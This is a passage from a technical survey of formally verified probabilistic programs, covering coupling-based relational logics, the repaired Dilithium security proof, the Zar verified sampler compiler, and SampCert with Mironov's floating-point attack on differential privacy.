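| Assignment | {Ψ with E₁ for x₁ and E′₂ for x₂} x := E ~ x := E′ {Ψ} | nothing |
| Paired sampling | {for every v, Ψ with v for x₁ and f(v) for x₂} x := draw ~ x := draw {Ψ} | uniform draws and a bijection f |
| One-sided sampling | {for every v, Ψ with v for x₁} x := draw ~ skip {Ψ} | nothing |
| Sequence | {Φ} c; c′ ~ d; d′ {Θ} | {Φ} c ~ d {Ψ} and {Ψ} c′ ~ d′ {Θ} |
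| Case | {Φ} c ~ d {Ψ} | a proof for initial states where some condition holds, and one for the rest |
| Synchronized loops | {Φ} while B do c ~ while B′ do d {Φ and not B₁} | Φ implies B₁ = B′₂, and the loop bodies preserve Φ |

Choosing f is the part of a proof that needs ingenuity. One-sided sampling is for a draw with no partner in the other program, so the proof has to work for every value of the draw. In the sequence rule, the first parts of the two programs have a coupling whose pairs all satisfy Ψ, and the second parts have a coupling from each such pair. Drawing a pair from the first coupling, and then drawing from the second coupling for that pair, gives a coupling for the whole programs.

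Hsu's first example is the simplest encryption scheme, which masks a secret bit s with a random key bit k. Hsu claims that the result r looks like a fresh random bit.

```
Mask:     k := fair bit;  r := k xor s
Random:   k := fair bit;  r := k
```

The judgment to prove is {true} Mask ~ Random {r₁ = r₂}. By the assignment rule, r₁ = r₂ holds at the end if k₁ xor s₁ = k₂ holds just before the last assignments. By the paired-sampling rule, this holds if there is a bijection f with v xor s₁ = f(v) for both values of v. If s₁ is 0, f(v) = v works, so the two key bits agree. If s₁ is 1, f(v) = 1 − v works, so they differ. The sequence rule joins the steps within each case, and the case rule joins the two cases. This proves the judgment, so r is a fair bit whatever the secret is.

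The proof requires no probability calculations. The coupling matters because one-sided sampling for both keys would require r₁ = r₂ to hold for all four combinations of key bits, and the equality fails for two of them.

The result covers only r. If the postcondition also required k₁ = k₂, the judgment would rightly be false for s = 1, because anyone who sees both k and r can work out s. A relational specification therefore has to include everything an observer can see.

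### A loop that stops at random

The loop rule requires both loops to stop at the same pass. This sounds too strict for loops with random exits, but the exits only have to agree under the coupling that the proof has chosen. Consider a program that hides a secret number s between −2 and 2 by adding noise:

```
repeat
    y := uniform choice from −10, …, 10
    z := y + s
until −8 ≤ z ≤ 8
return z
```

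Without the check, a result of 12 would reveal that s is 2. A coupling proves that, with the check, the result reveals nothing about s. Consider a run with s = 2 and a run with s = −1. The first stops if y is between −10 and 6, the second if y is between −7 and 9. The coupling matches each stopping value y in the first run with y + 3 in the second, and matches the four remaining values on each side in any order. This matching is a bijection, and under it the two loops stop at the same pass and return the same z, so z has the same distribution for both secrets. The same argument works for any two secrets in the range.

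This technique is called rejection sampling. The cost here is that the program discards 4 of every 21 draws on average.

### Approximate judgments

An approximate judgment attaches two numbers to the comparison, a factor k and an additive term δ. With equality as the postcondition, it states that every event S satisfies

Pr₁[S] ≤ k·Pr₂[S] + δ,

where the subscripts refer to the first and second program. Barthe, Köpf, Olmedo and Zanella-Béguelin designed a logic of this kind, called apRHL, in 2013. Hsu extended it, mainly to prove differential privacy. The inequality goes in one direction only, and the other direction needs its own proof.

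A larger k can allow a smaller δ. With the code as the first program and the specification as the second, the three-action agent satisfies the inequality with k = 1 and δ = 0.02, with k = 2 and δ = 0.01, or with k = 3 and δ = 0. A guarantee about unbounded costs, such as a quantilizer's, needs a proof with δ = 0.

Over a sequence, the factors multiply and the additive terms add. To see why, suppose that the first parts of two programs satisfy the inequality with k and δ, and that the second parts satisfy it with k′ and δ′ whenever they start from equal states. Fix an event S. For each intermediate state x, let h(x) be k′ times the probability that the second program ends in S from x, or 1 if that is smaller. From x, the first program ends in S with probability at most h(x) + δ′. Because h lies between 0 and 1, its average over the first program's intermediate states is at most k times its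 average over the second program's, plus δ. Together this gives

Pr₁[S] ≤ k·k′·Pr₂[S] + δ + δ′.

Papers usually write the factor k as e^ε, so that ε and δ both add up over successive choices. An agent whose code satisfies k = 1.0001 and δ = 10⁻⁹ at each choice satisfies k = 1.105 and δ = 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 choices.

### Agreement up to a bad event

Many approximate proofs compare programs that behave identically unless something rare happens. The proof adds a "bad" flag to both programs, and each program sets its flag when the rare event occurs. An exact relational proof then shows that the flags agree at the end and that, if they are unset, all other variables agree too. The additive error is therefore at most the probability that the flag is set. That probability concerns a single program, so any single-program method can bound it.

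A standard example in cryptography compares two programs that answer questions with random strings of l bits. One draws a string independently for each new question. The other draws only from strings it has not yet used. They agree until the first program repeats a string. The chance of a repeat at the i-th question is at most (i − 1)/2^l, so over q questions it is at most q(q − 1)/2^(l+1).

*Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) proves the slightly looser bound q(q + 1)/2^(l+1) for every adversary that makes at most q queries. The paper uses an approximate relational logic and notes that an exact relational proof combined with a separate bound on repeats would also work. For 32-bit strings, the bound is about 0.0001 after 1,000 queries and 0.012 after 10,000. After 100,000 queries it exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

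A plain pRHL judgment is sometimes too weak for such arguments, because it specifies which pairs of states can occur but not how often. In Hsu's example, two random walks start an even distance apart, and the coupling makes them move in opposite directions until they meet and together afterwards. The judgment guarantees that the walks coincide once they have met, but doesn't give the probability that they meet within a given time. Hsu therefore designed an extension that also outputs a combined program, which runs both walks using shared randomness. The probability that the walks still differ is then an ordinary property of that single program.

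### The Dilithium proof and its gap

EasyCrypt is a proof assistant for cryptographic proofs of this kind. A typical proof is a chain of programs that starts with the real system under attack and ends with one that is clearly secure. For each pair of consecutive programs, the proof bounds how much the attacker's chance of success changes.

In 2023, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*, used EasyCrypt on Dilithium, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, had chosen it for standardization the year before. To sign a message m, Dilithium runs a rejection sampler:

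```
repeat
    draw a random value w, with some private data
    c := H(w, m)
    z := response computed from c, the private data and the secret key
until z passes the check
return w, z
```

H is a hash function. As in the example with the secret number, z is random noise plus a term that depends on the secret key, and the check discards values that would leak information about the key. At the lowest of Dilithium's three security levels, each attempt fails with probability at most 49/64, so a signature takes at most 4.3 attempts on average.

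The security proof treats H as a table of independent random values, each drawn when someone first looks it up. To show that seeing signatures does not help an attacker forge new ones, the proof replaces the signer with a simulator that has no secret key. The simulator chooses c and z first, computes a matching w, and then overwrites the table so that H(w, m) equals c.

Earlier proofs made this replacement through an intermediate signer that draws c at random and writes it into the table only after a successful attempt. Its signatures have the right distribution, but the attacker can also read the table, whose distribution is slightly wrong. In real signing, a failed attempt leaves the entry that made it fail in the table. The intermediate signer leaves no such entry, so a later lookup draws a fresh c, which may well pass. The table is therefore biased towards entries that pass.

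Suppose, as an extreme case, that only one w is possible for the message and that half of all values of c pass. Then real signing loops forever for half of all tables, while the intermediate signer always finds a passing c and writes it into the table. With many possible values of w, the shift is very small, but a proof still has to bound it.

Barbosa and colleagues found the gap while trying to formalize a variant of a 2018 proof by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner, who confirmed the gap. Lyubashevsky's 2012 proof of a related scheme has the same gap, but its final bound is correct because the rest of the analysis was loose. In a relational proof, the postcondition must relate the programs' states, including the table, so this kind of omission is hard to miss. Barbosa and colleagues argue that formal verification would have caught the gap before Dilithium was submitted to NIST.

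### The repair and its cost

The new proof adds one more signer to the chain and has three steps.

1. The first new signer draws a fresh c at every attempt and writes it into the table, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This removes the lean towards passing entries. An attacker can notice the change only if the table already had an entry for (w, m).
2. The next signer keeps only the entries from successful attempts. The tables now differ only at values of w that the attacker never saw, so noticing the change requires guessing one of them.
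3. The simulator replaces this signer. The definition of the simulator bounds the error directly.

The first step is an up-to-bad argument inside a loop with no upper limit on its passes, so the proof changes one pass at a time. Let p be the probability that an attempt fails and g the probability of the likeliest w. The attacker requests q_S signatures and looks up q_H table entries. Consider pass j of request i, counting both from 0. The signer reaches this pass with probability p^j. By then the table has, on average, at most i/(1 − p) + q_H + j entries, and the new w matches each of them with probability at most g. The cost of changing this pass is therefore at most

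p^j · g · (i/(1 − p) + q_H + j).

Because p^j shrinks geometrically, the sum over infinitely many passes is finite. Over all requests, the total is at most

q_S · g · ((q_S + 1)/(2(1 − p)²) + q_H/(1 − p)).

The second step adds at most q_S · q_H · g/(1 − p).

The proof has to use the average number of entries, because the sum would no longer converge with a worst-case count for the earlier requests. Relational rules don't provide such averages, so the proof also uses an expectation logic that EasyCrypt had recently gained. This logic is based on Kozen's work, from which pGCL also descends.

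The repaired bound is weaker than the one in Dilithium's submission, which gave the additive loss as 2⁻²⁵⁴ for all parameter sets. At the lowest security level, with 2⁶⁴ signatures and 2¹²⁸ lookups, the loss is now 2⁻²⁰⁶ for ordinary attackers and 2⁻⁵⁸ for attackers who can query H with a quantum computer. At the higher levels it is at most 2⁻³⁶⁰. Even 2⁻⁵⁸ is only about 3 in 10¹⁸, so the scheme's parameters could stay the same. Barbosa and colleagues confirmed this in a notice to NIST's forum and urged researchers who had used this signing technique in other papers to check their proofs.

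The EasyCrypt proof is about 6,000 lines long and covers only ordinary attackers. The proof for quantum attackers is on paper, because EasyCrypt's support for them was still incomplete. The checked version assumes that a large public matrix is truly random, but real implementations expand it from a short seed. The value of p relies on a heuristic, and a separate computer-algebra calculation supplies the bound on g. All of these belong to the trusted base.

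A newer formalization in the proof assistant Lean, VCVio's *Fiat-Shamir-with-aborts transform*, limits the number of attempts and returns nothing if all of them fail. If each attempt fails with probability 49/64 and the limit is 100, signing would return nothing about 2.5 times in 10¹².

### Draws at different times

Synchronized rules apply only when matching draws occur at the same point in both programs. Rewriting one program can sometimes align the draws. To compare a loop that tosses a coin 10 times with one that tosses it 15 times, Hsu splits the longer loop into 10 passes and 5 more, pairs the first 10 with the shorter loop, and handles the last 5 with a one-sided loop rule. That rule requires the unpaired loop to terminate with probability 1, because a coupling can relate only distributions with the same total probability.

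Rewriting doesn't always work. Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic*, compare two programs that each return a function:

```
Eager:   b := fair bit
         return a function that returns b
Lazy:    memo := empty
         return a function that puts a fair bit in memo if memo
         is empty, and then returns the value of memo
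```

No user of the function can tell the programs apart. But Eager tosses its coin at the start and Lazy tosses it at the first call, and any amount of other code may run in between. Eager's toss has already been handled in the proof by the time Lazy's comes up, so the paired-sampling rule no longer applies.

The same difficulty arises for stochastic agents. An implementation of posterior sampling might draw each part of its model only when the agent first needs it, instead of drawing the whole model at the start of an episode. This can save a lot of computation without changing the distribution.

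EasyCrypt has rules for moving a random draw earlier or later, and the second step of the Dilithium proof uses this kind of argument to postpone the draw of w until the attacker has finished. But these rules were shown to work for a simple language with global variables, where one can check that two statements use separate memory. In a language with first-class functions and memory allocated at run time, such swaps are hard to justify.

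Gregersen and colleagues solve this with presampling tapes in a logic called Clutch. A tape is a list of future random results that the proof can fill in advance. When Eager tosses its coin and gets b, the proof puts the same b on a tape attached to Lazy's coin. From then on, either memo is empty and b is on the tape, or memo contains b. When Lazy tosses its coin, it takes b from the tape, so both functions return b. No program instruction can put anything on a tape, so in a real run all tapes stay empty and the coin is an ordinary coin. The tapes can therefore be deleted from the program without changing its behavior.

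Clutch is a separation logic, so its assertions also express which part of a program owns which piece of memory. It uses this ownership to track both the tape and memo.

A Clutch proof establishes contextual refinement. A program e refines a program e′ if no well-typed larger program is more likely to terminate when it uses e than when it uses e′. This covers output probabilities too, because the larger program can loop forever unless the output is, say, "reverse". In pGCL, every program refines one that never stops, whereas under contextual refinement a program that never stops refines every program of its type. Proving that code contextually refines its specification therefore gives only upper limits on the code's termination and output probabilities, and showing that the distributions are equal requires a proof in both directions.

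### Error as a budget

*Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Haselwarter, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Approxis, a logic that extends approximate relational proofs to programs that use functions as values and modify memory. Its successor, Foxtrot, uses the same notion of approximate coupling, which *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) defines through averages. Let R be a relation between outcomes, and let X and Y be functions from outcomes to numbers between 0 and 1 such that X(a) ≤ Y(b) whenever R relates a to b. Two distributions have an approximate coupling for R with error δ if, for all such X and Y, the average of X under the first is at most the average of Y under the second plus δ.

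The definition has no multiplicative parameter, and if R is equality, it bounds the additive error by δ. X and Y are bounded post-expectations, so the definition expresses in relational form what pGCL expresses with pre-expectations.

Error credits make such bounds easier to manage. *Error Credits* introduced them in Eris, a logic for single programs, where a credit of δ lets a proof ignore events with total probability at most δ. A proof can divide its credit among parts of the program. It can also give different amounts to different random outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

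Credits can also prove exact results about rejection samplers. The earlier program for choosing one of six values draws a number from 0 to 7 and repeats if it is 6 or 7, which happens with probability 1/4. A proof that starts with a credit of δ can assign nothing to the acceptable draws and 4δ to the others, since 3/4·0 + 1/4·4δ = δ. Each repetition therefore multiplies the credit by four. If the credit starts at one in a million, it exceeds 1 after ten repetitions. The proof can then stop, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Since this works for every positive δ, the actual error is zero.

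Li and colleagues use this kind of induction, among other techniques, to verify *randombytes_uniform*, a function in the Sodium cryptography library. Their proof is about a version written in the small language that Foxtrot covers, so someone still has to relate that version to the library's compiled code.

### Several threads

Foxtrot, from November 2025, is the first logic to prove contextual refinement for programs with functions as values, randomness and concurrent threads. In one example, one thread draws a number x from 0 to 7 while another draws a number y from 0 to 31, and the program returns 32x + y. The specification is a single draw from 0 to 255. To prove refinement, the proof puts both threads' future results on tapes and couples them with the single draw, using the bijection that maps each pair (x, y) to 32x + y. Each thread then reads its own tape, whatever order the threads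 run in.

At every step, the scheduler makes a demonic choice of which thread runs next. As in pGCL, this choice may depend on past random results but not on future ones. If a proof could put future results on the specification's tapes, it could construct a scheduler for the specification whose choices depend on them. Li and colleagues prove that allowing this would be unsound. Clutch and Approxis allow tapes on both sides because their programs have only one thread. In Foxtrot, showing that the single draw refines the two-thread program requires a different argument.

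In another example, one thread reads a shared variable that a second thread may already have changed from 0 to 1, so the scheduler effectively chooses the value. The first thread then adds a fair random bit and keeps the remainder after division by 2. Foxtrot uses the coupling from the masking proof, with this value as s, to prove that the result is equivalent to a fair bit.

Foxtrot compares programs by the highest termination probability that any scheduler can achieve. Two programs can therefore count as equivalent even if one can hang under some schedules and the other cannot. Li and colleagues leave a version that rules this out to future work, so an agent that must always act in time needs a separate proof that it terminates under every schedule.

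## Zar: compiling a conditioned program into coin flips

Zar is a compiler whose proof covers every sampler it produces, whereas a relational proof covers one sampler at a time. The user writes a short program that describes a distribution, and Zar turns it into an executable sampler whose only source of randomness is a stream of fair bits. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022) carried out the proof in Coq, a proof assistant, in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*. As far as they know, no earlier verified compiler handled both loops and conditioning. Conditioning matters for stochastic agents because many act on a sample from a posterior.

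### Programs with observations

Zar's source language is cpGCL, a conditional version of pGCL. It has no demonic choice and adds the command observe B, which discards every run in which the condition B is false. The posterior is the distribution over the remaining runs, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that one toss has come up heads. This program describes the posterior:

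```
(bias := high 1/2⊕ bias := low);
if bias = high then (toss := heads 3/4⊕ toss := tails)
               else (toss := heads 1/4⊕ toss := tails);
observe toss = heads
```

The weakest pre-expectation of F for observe B is F where B holds and 0 elsewhere. The other commands keep their pGCL rules. Let F be 1 if the bias is high and 0 otherwise. Then wp(P, F) is 1/2·3/4 = 3/8, the probability that the bias is high and the run survives. With the constant 1 in place of F, the result is 3/8 + 1/2·1/4 = 1/2, the probability that a run survives at all. The conditional pre-expectation is the ratio

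cwp(P, F) = wp(P, F) / wp(P, 1),

which is 3/4 here. This is Bayes' rule, with the probability of the evidence in the denominator. Other choices of F give other posterior averages. If F is the chance that the next toss lands heads, which is 3/4 for the high bias and 1/4 for the low one, the ratio is 5/8.

Bagnall and colleagues use a denominator that also counts runs that never end, because such runs don't contradict any observation. The two denominators are equal for programs that terminate with probability 1, the only kind that Zar supports. If the observation has probability 0, there is no posterior, and the correctness theorem excludes this case.

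Bagnall (2023), in *Formally Verified Samplers From Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, points out that conditioning is equivalent to an outer loop that restarts the program whenever an observation fails. Let a stand for wp(P, F) and s for the probability that a run passes every observation. The average value of F under the restarting program is then a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + …, which equals a/s. A sampler can therefore draw from a posterior without calculating it.

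Because the sampler discards runs that don't match the observations, it can need many attempts to produce one sample. With one observed head, it needs two on average. After ten heads and ten tails in a given order, the posterior is exactly 1/2 again, but the sampler keeps a run with probability only (3/16)¹⁰, so a sample takes about 19 million attempts on average. Bagnall suggests compiling to Markov chain Monte Carlo instead, which approximates the posterior, but leaves this to future work.

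### From program to tree

Zar first turns the program and its initial state into a choice-fix tree. Such a tree has four kinds of node. A leaf holds a final state, and a fail node marks a violated observation. A choice node has a probability p and two subtrees. A fix node represents a loop through its starting state, its condition, a function that generates the tree for one pass, and a function that generates the tree for whatever follows the loop. The coin program has no loop, so its tree is small:

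```
choice 1/2
├─ choice 3/4
│  ├─ leaf: bias = high
│  └─ fail
└─ choice 1/4
   ├─ leaf: bias = low
   └─ fail
```

Bagnall and colleagues define a tree's conditional pre-expectation by rules like those for programs, and prove that it always equals the program's.

Zar uses the tree because the probabilities in a cpGCL program can depend on variables. For example, a program may continue with probability 1/(k + 1), where k counts the passes so far. It is not always possible to rewrite the text of such a program to use only fair bits. At a node of the tree, the state is known, so the probability is a specific number.

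A cleaning step then removes choices with probability 0 or 1 and reduces all fractions to lowest terms. The next step replaces each remaining biased choice with a small tree of fair ones.

### A 2/3 choice from fair bits

Two fair bits have four equally likely results. To get "true" with probability 2/3, let two of them mean true, one mean false and one mean "try again". If both results that start with 0 mean true, the second bit is unnecessary after a 0:

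| Bits | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | true |
| 11 | false |
| 10 | start again |

The bit strings that end in true are 0, 100, 10100 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on. These add up to 2/3.

For a probability n/d, Zar takes the smallest integer m for which 2^m is at least d. It builds a tree with 2^m leaves, of which n are labeled true, d − n false and the remaining 2^m − d "try again". Of the d leaves that give an answer, n are true, so the probability of true is n/d. Since 2^(m−1) is smaller than d, more than half of the leaves give an answer, so sampling takes fewer than two attempts and fewer than 2m bits on average.

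Uniform choice works the same way, like the earlier program that picks one of six values with three fair bits. Programmers often take a shortcut and use the remainder after dividing a random integer by the number of options. With three random bits and six options, 6 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, so 0 and 1 each have probability 1/4 and the other four values each have probability 1/8. This fault, called modulo bias, is tiny when a large random integer selects among a few options, but it grows with the number of options. With 32-bit integers and three billion options, about 1.3 billion options are twice as likely as the rest.

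Bagnall and colleagues use modulo bias to show that even uniform sampling can go wrong, and note that this bias has broken cryptographic guarantees. They cite an attack on the ECDSA signature scheme that needs less than one bit of leaked information about the secret random number used in a signature.

The documentation of the OCaml package, *Zar OCaml*, describes a related fault in biased choices. Programs usually choose an option with probability p by testing whether a random floating-point number is below p, and rounding shifts the resulting probability slightly. If the random number is always a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, for example, so is the probability, and it therefore cannot equal 2/3.

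### From tree to running code

A sampler that may retry has no upper limit on its running time, so Zar unfolds the tree into an interaction tree, a data structure that can be infinite. Each node can return a value, read one bit and continue in the matching subtree, or take a silent step that does nothing. Zar first converts every fail node into a special result, then replaces that result with a jump back to the root, creating the outer loop that implements conditioning.

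In the coin example, one bit selects the bias. If the sampler uses two bits for the toss, each attempt takes three bits and each sample takes six on average. A program that made the 3/4 choice directly would need only two bits.

Ordinary induction doesn't apply to infinite trees, so Bagnall cuts the tree off at a finite depth, calculates the pre-expectation there, and takes the limit as the depth grows. For the 2/3 choice, cutting after one, three and five bits gives 1/2, 5/8 and 21/32 as the probability of true. Many facts about the infinite tree then follow from induction over finite trees. Bagnall turned the technique into a general Coq library, AlgCo. Zar, including much of this library, has 5,629 lines of specification and 9,339 lines of proof.

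Coq's extraction mechanism translates the sampler into OCaml. A driver of a few lines walks through the tree and calls OCaml's random generator whenever a node needs a bit. A Python package wraps the extracted samplers for uniform choice.

### The equidistribution theorem

The compiler's main correctness theorem concerns a single sample. For every program P, initial state and post-expectation F, the expected value of F on the sampler's output is cwp(P, F), provided the bits are independent and fair and the observations don't have probability 0. The compiled program therefore samples exactly from the posterior.

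The equidistribution theorem restates this in terms of long-run frequencies. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be infinite streams of bits, one for each sample, and let f(x) be the sampler's output on stream x. For a property Q of final states, let [Q] be 1 where Q holds and 0 elsewhere. Then

lim (n → ∞) 1/n · ([Q(f(x₀))] + … + [Q(f(xₙ₋₁))]) = cwp(P, [Q]).

In words, the share of samples with property Q approaches the posterior probability of Q.

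The theorem assumes that the streams are uniformly distributed in a strong sense. The share of streams that begin with 100, for example, must approach 1/8. The share must also approach the correct probability when the collection of starting strings is infinite, so the share of streams that begin with 0, 100, 10100 or a later string in that series must approach 2/3. The 2/3 sampler returns true on exactly these streams, so the theorem's claim about this sampler follows directly from the assumption.

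The assumption makes sense only for collections of strings that a program could list, because no sequence of streams can satisfy it for every collection. Given any sequence, one can collect the first k + 1 bits of the first stream, the first k + 2 bits of the second, and so on. Every stream in the sequence begins with a string from this collection, but a stream of fair bits does so with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Bagnall's background chapter requires the collections to be computable, but the definition printed beside the theorem, in both the dissertation and the earlier paper, says only "countable", so no sequence satisfies it as written. Requiring computable collections there too fixes the problem, because the proof uses the assumption for just one collection, the strings that lead to an output with property Q. The theorem then holds for every Q that a program can check, and almost every sequence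 of streams satisfies the assumption.

A sampler can also run forever. The 2/3 sampler does so on the stream 101010…, although such streams have total probability 0. Bagnall therefore notes that the theorem holds with probability 1.

An agent that acts repeatedly needs more than correct frequencies. The sequence true, true, false, true, true, false, … has the right share of each value, but an opponent could predict every action. The theorem about single samples gives more than correct frequencies. If each sample uses fresh, independent fair bits, the samples are independent of one another. Guarantees about agents over many steps usually require this independence.

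### Measured cost and error

Bagnall and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from each of their test programs. One program simulates a fair coin with a biased one by tossing the biased coin in pairs until the two results in a pair differ, then returning the first result of that pair. Another counts the heads before the first tail and conditions on the count being prime.

| Program | Bits per sample | Additive error |
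|---|---|---|
| Fair coin from a coin of bias 2/3 | 12.0 | 0.0020 |
| Fair coin from a coin of bias 1/20 | 135.0 | 0.0028 |
| Prime number of heads, bias 1/2 | 9.7 | 0.0023 |
| Prime number of heads, bias 1/5 | 142.5 | 0.0007 |
| Die with 6 sides | 3.7 | 0.0039 |
| Die with 200 sides | 9.0 | 0.018 |
| Die with 10,000 sides | 15.6 | 0.124 |
| Discrete Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 26.7 | 0.0027 |

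The largest die's error of 0.124 is close to the 0.125 or so that a perfect die would show when each side comes up only about ten times. The measurements are consistent with the proof, but they could not have revealed a small bias.

The method wastes random bits. Making a fair coin from one of bias 2/3 takes 4.5 biased tosses on average, so 12 bits per sample means 8/3 bits per toss, which is the average when the sampler always reads two bits and doesn't take the shortcut after a 0. With a bias of 1/20, each toss takes about 6.4 bits on average, whereas the program in McIver and Morgan's book that reads the binary digits of p averages two for any p. In the prime example with bias 1/5, only about 4% of runs satisfy the observation, so a sample takes 26 attempts on average.

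Zar does much better on dice. Any sampler for a 200-sided die needs at least 7.6 bits on average, and Zar's uses 9.0. The unverified C version of the Fast Loaded Dice Roller used as many bits but took 6 milliseconds to draw 100,000 samples, compared with 105 for Zar in OCaml. In Python, both took about 290 milliseconds.

The largest example simulates a race in which a hare, jumping random distances, chases a tortoise with an unknown head start. Without an observation, the average head start is 4.5 and a sample takes 194 bits. Given that the race lasted at least 20 steps, the average head start rises to 6.4 and a sample takes 1,377 bits. Bagnall and colleagues also used Zar's uniform sampler when training an image classifier, with a negligible effect on training performance.

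For a learning agent, the time to build a sampler may matter more than the time per sample, because an agent whose posterior changes after every observation would have to build a new sampler each time. According to *Zar OCaml*, building a die with 500,000 sides takes 1.83 seconds, and drawing a million samples from it takes 2.19 seconds. The memory for a biased coin also grows with the denominator of its probability. In the coin example, you can avoid the 19 million attempts by working out the posterior by hand and compiling a single biased choice. But when heads outnumber tails by 20, the denominator of that choice is 3²⁰ + 1, or about 3.5 billion.

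### Limits and trusted base

Bagnall and colleagues state four limits of Zar. It handles only discrete distributions, all probabilities in the program must be rational, the program must terminate with probability 1, and Zar gives no guarantee about time, memory or the number of bits used.

The second limit is less strict than it sounds, because a loop of choices with rational probabilities can produce a result with an irrational probability. One of the test programs returns true with probability e^(−1/2), about 0.61. For continuous distributions, Bagnall suggests generating a random real number one binary digit at a time. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) is more recent work on that problem.

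The sampler has no time limit, which matters for an agent that has to act by a deadline. Cutting the sampler off and taking a default action changes the distribution, though often very little. The probability that the 2/3 sampler has not finished after ten attempts is 4⁻¹⁰, so stopping there causes an additive error of at most one in a million.

Zar's proof also doesn't show that the program describes the intended posterior. Bagnall and colleagues give a formula for the prime example that is correct only for a bias of 1/2, although their program and measurements are right for the other biases too. If the mistake had been in the program, Zar would have produced an exact sampler for the wrong distribution. Ruling this out requires a separate proof about the program's pre-expectation, which one can then combine with Zar's theorems.

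The trusted base consists of

- the Coq proof checker, with the OCaml compiler and runtime on which it depends
- the axioms added to Coq, including the law of excluded middle
- the definitions of the conditional pre-expectation and of equidistribution
- the extraction mechanism and the OCaml driver
- the hardware and the source of random bits.

Versions for other languages add some code of their own. In *Zar Haskell*, for example, the trusted code includes conversions between two types of integer.

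### True and pseudorandom bits

By default, the driver takes its bits from OCaml's Random module, a pseudorandom generator that deterministically expands a short seed into a long stream of bits. Bagnall and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted samplers are correct only if these bits are uniformly distributed in the theorem's sense. Strictly speaking, no pseudorandom generator can satisfy this. Each seed determines a stream, so a program can list the beginnings of all the generator's streams, which makes the collection for which the assumption fails computable.

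The additive error is also close to its maximum. With a 128-bit seed, a generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. The output is one of those strings with probability 1 under the generator and at most 2⁻¹²⁸ under fair bits.

A weaker guarantee holds if the generator is cryptographically secure, meaning that no feasible computation without access to the seed can tell its output from fair bits with more than some tiny advantage ε. If an agent's probability of reversing were more than ε higher with this generator than with fair bits, one could tell the two sources apart by simulating the agent and its environment and checking whether the agent reverses. If that simulation is feasible, this would contradict the generator's security. The same argument applies to any feasibly checkable event, so the probability of each such event changes by at most ε.

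This guarantee rests on a computational assumption. A proof that secure generators exist would also prove that P differs from NP, so in practice people trust generators because attempts to break them have failed. Even this assumption would be hard to defend for OCaml's Random module, which is not meant for cryptographic use.

The guarantee is also only additive, so a quantilizer's bound on unbounded costs doesn't automatically carry over. Hard prohibitions do carry over, because any finite string from the generator is also a possible string of fair bits. If no string of bits makes the sampler return "reverse", no generator can make it do so.

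A physical source replaces the computational assumption with the physical assumption that the bits are fair and independent. We can calculate the effect of small departures from fairness. If each bit is 0 with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, whatever the earlier bits were, the 2/3 sampler returns true with a probability between 0.653 and 0.680. *Zar OCaml* lets users supply their own bits and suggests NIST's randomness beacon as a possible source. But the beacon publishes its values, so it would not suit an agent whose actions must stay unpredictable to others.

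## SampCert: verified noise for differential privacy

SampCert is a library of a few samplers that people proved correct one by one in Lean, whereas Zar compiles any suitable program. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon Web Services runs these samplers in production. They generate the random noise that hides individual records in published statistics, where a sampling error too small to affect any average can still expose a whole database.

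A randomized program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Someone who sees the output can then revise the odds that a given person's record is in the database by a factor of at most e^ε.

The inequality bounds the factor by which the program's output distributions on the two databases can differ. Suppose the code's output probabilities differ from those of an ε-private specification by a factor of at most k in either direction. The factors k, e^ε and k multiply, so the code is private with parameter ε + 2 ln k. For k = 1.001, this adds only about 0.002 to ε.

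An additive error is much more dangerous. If we know only that the code is within δ of the specification, we have to add (1 + e^ε)δ to the right side of the inequality. A program that publishes the entire database with probability δ can satisfy this weaker inequality. And if some output is possible for D but not for D′, no ε is large enough to satisfy the original one. For example, a program that adds a random even number to a count reveals whether the count is odd, however large the noise.

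### The floating-point attack

A count changes by at most 1 when one record changes. The usual way to publish it privately is to add Laplace noise, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/λ), with λ = 1/ε. Shifting this density by 1 changes it by a factor of at most e^ε at every point. Textbook code draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −λ ln U and picks the sign with a fair coin flip.

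Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that this code is not private in floating-point arithmetic. All four general-purpose privacy systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable.

The cause is gaps in the noise. Suppose the count is 100 and λ is a million. Just below 1, the possible values of U are 2⁻⁵³ apart, so the smallest noise values are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Floating-point numbers near 100 are only 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so the code can output only about one in 7,800 of them. If the count is 101, the code can output equally few of them, and most are different. The gaps are narrower for larger noise, but a single output still has an almost 40% chance of ruling out one of the two counts. In exact arithmetic, an output could change the odds between the two counts by at most one part in a million.

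Mironov turned this into an attack on PINQ, one of the four systems. The attack queries the number of records that start with each possible character, repeating each query until only one count remains possible. It then extends the prefixes that occur by one character. This recovered a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a nominal total ε below one in a million. A histogram of the noise would not have shown the flaw, because the gaps are far narrower than the bars.

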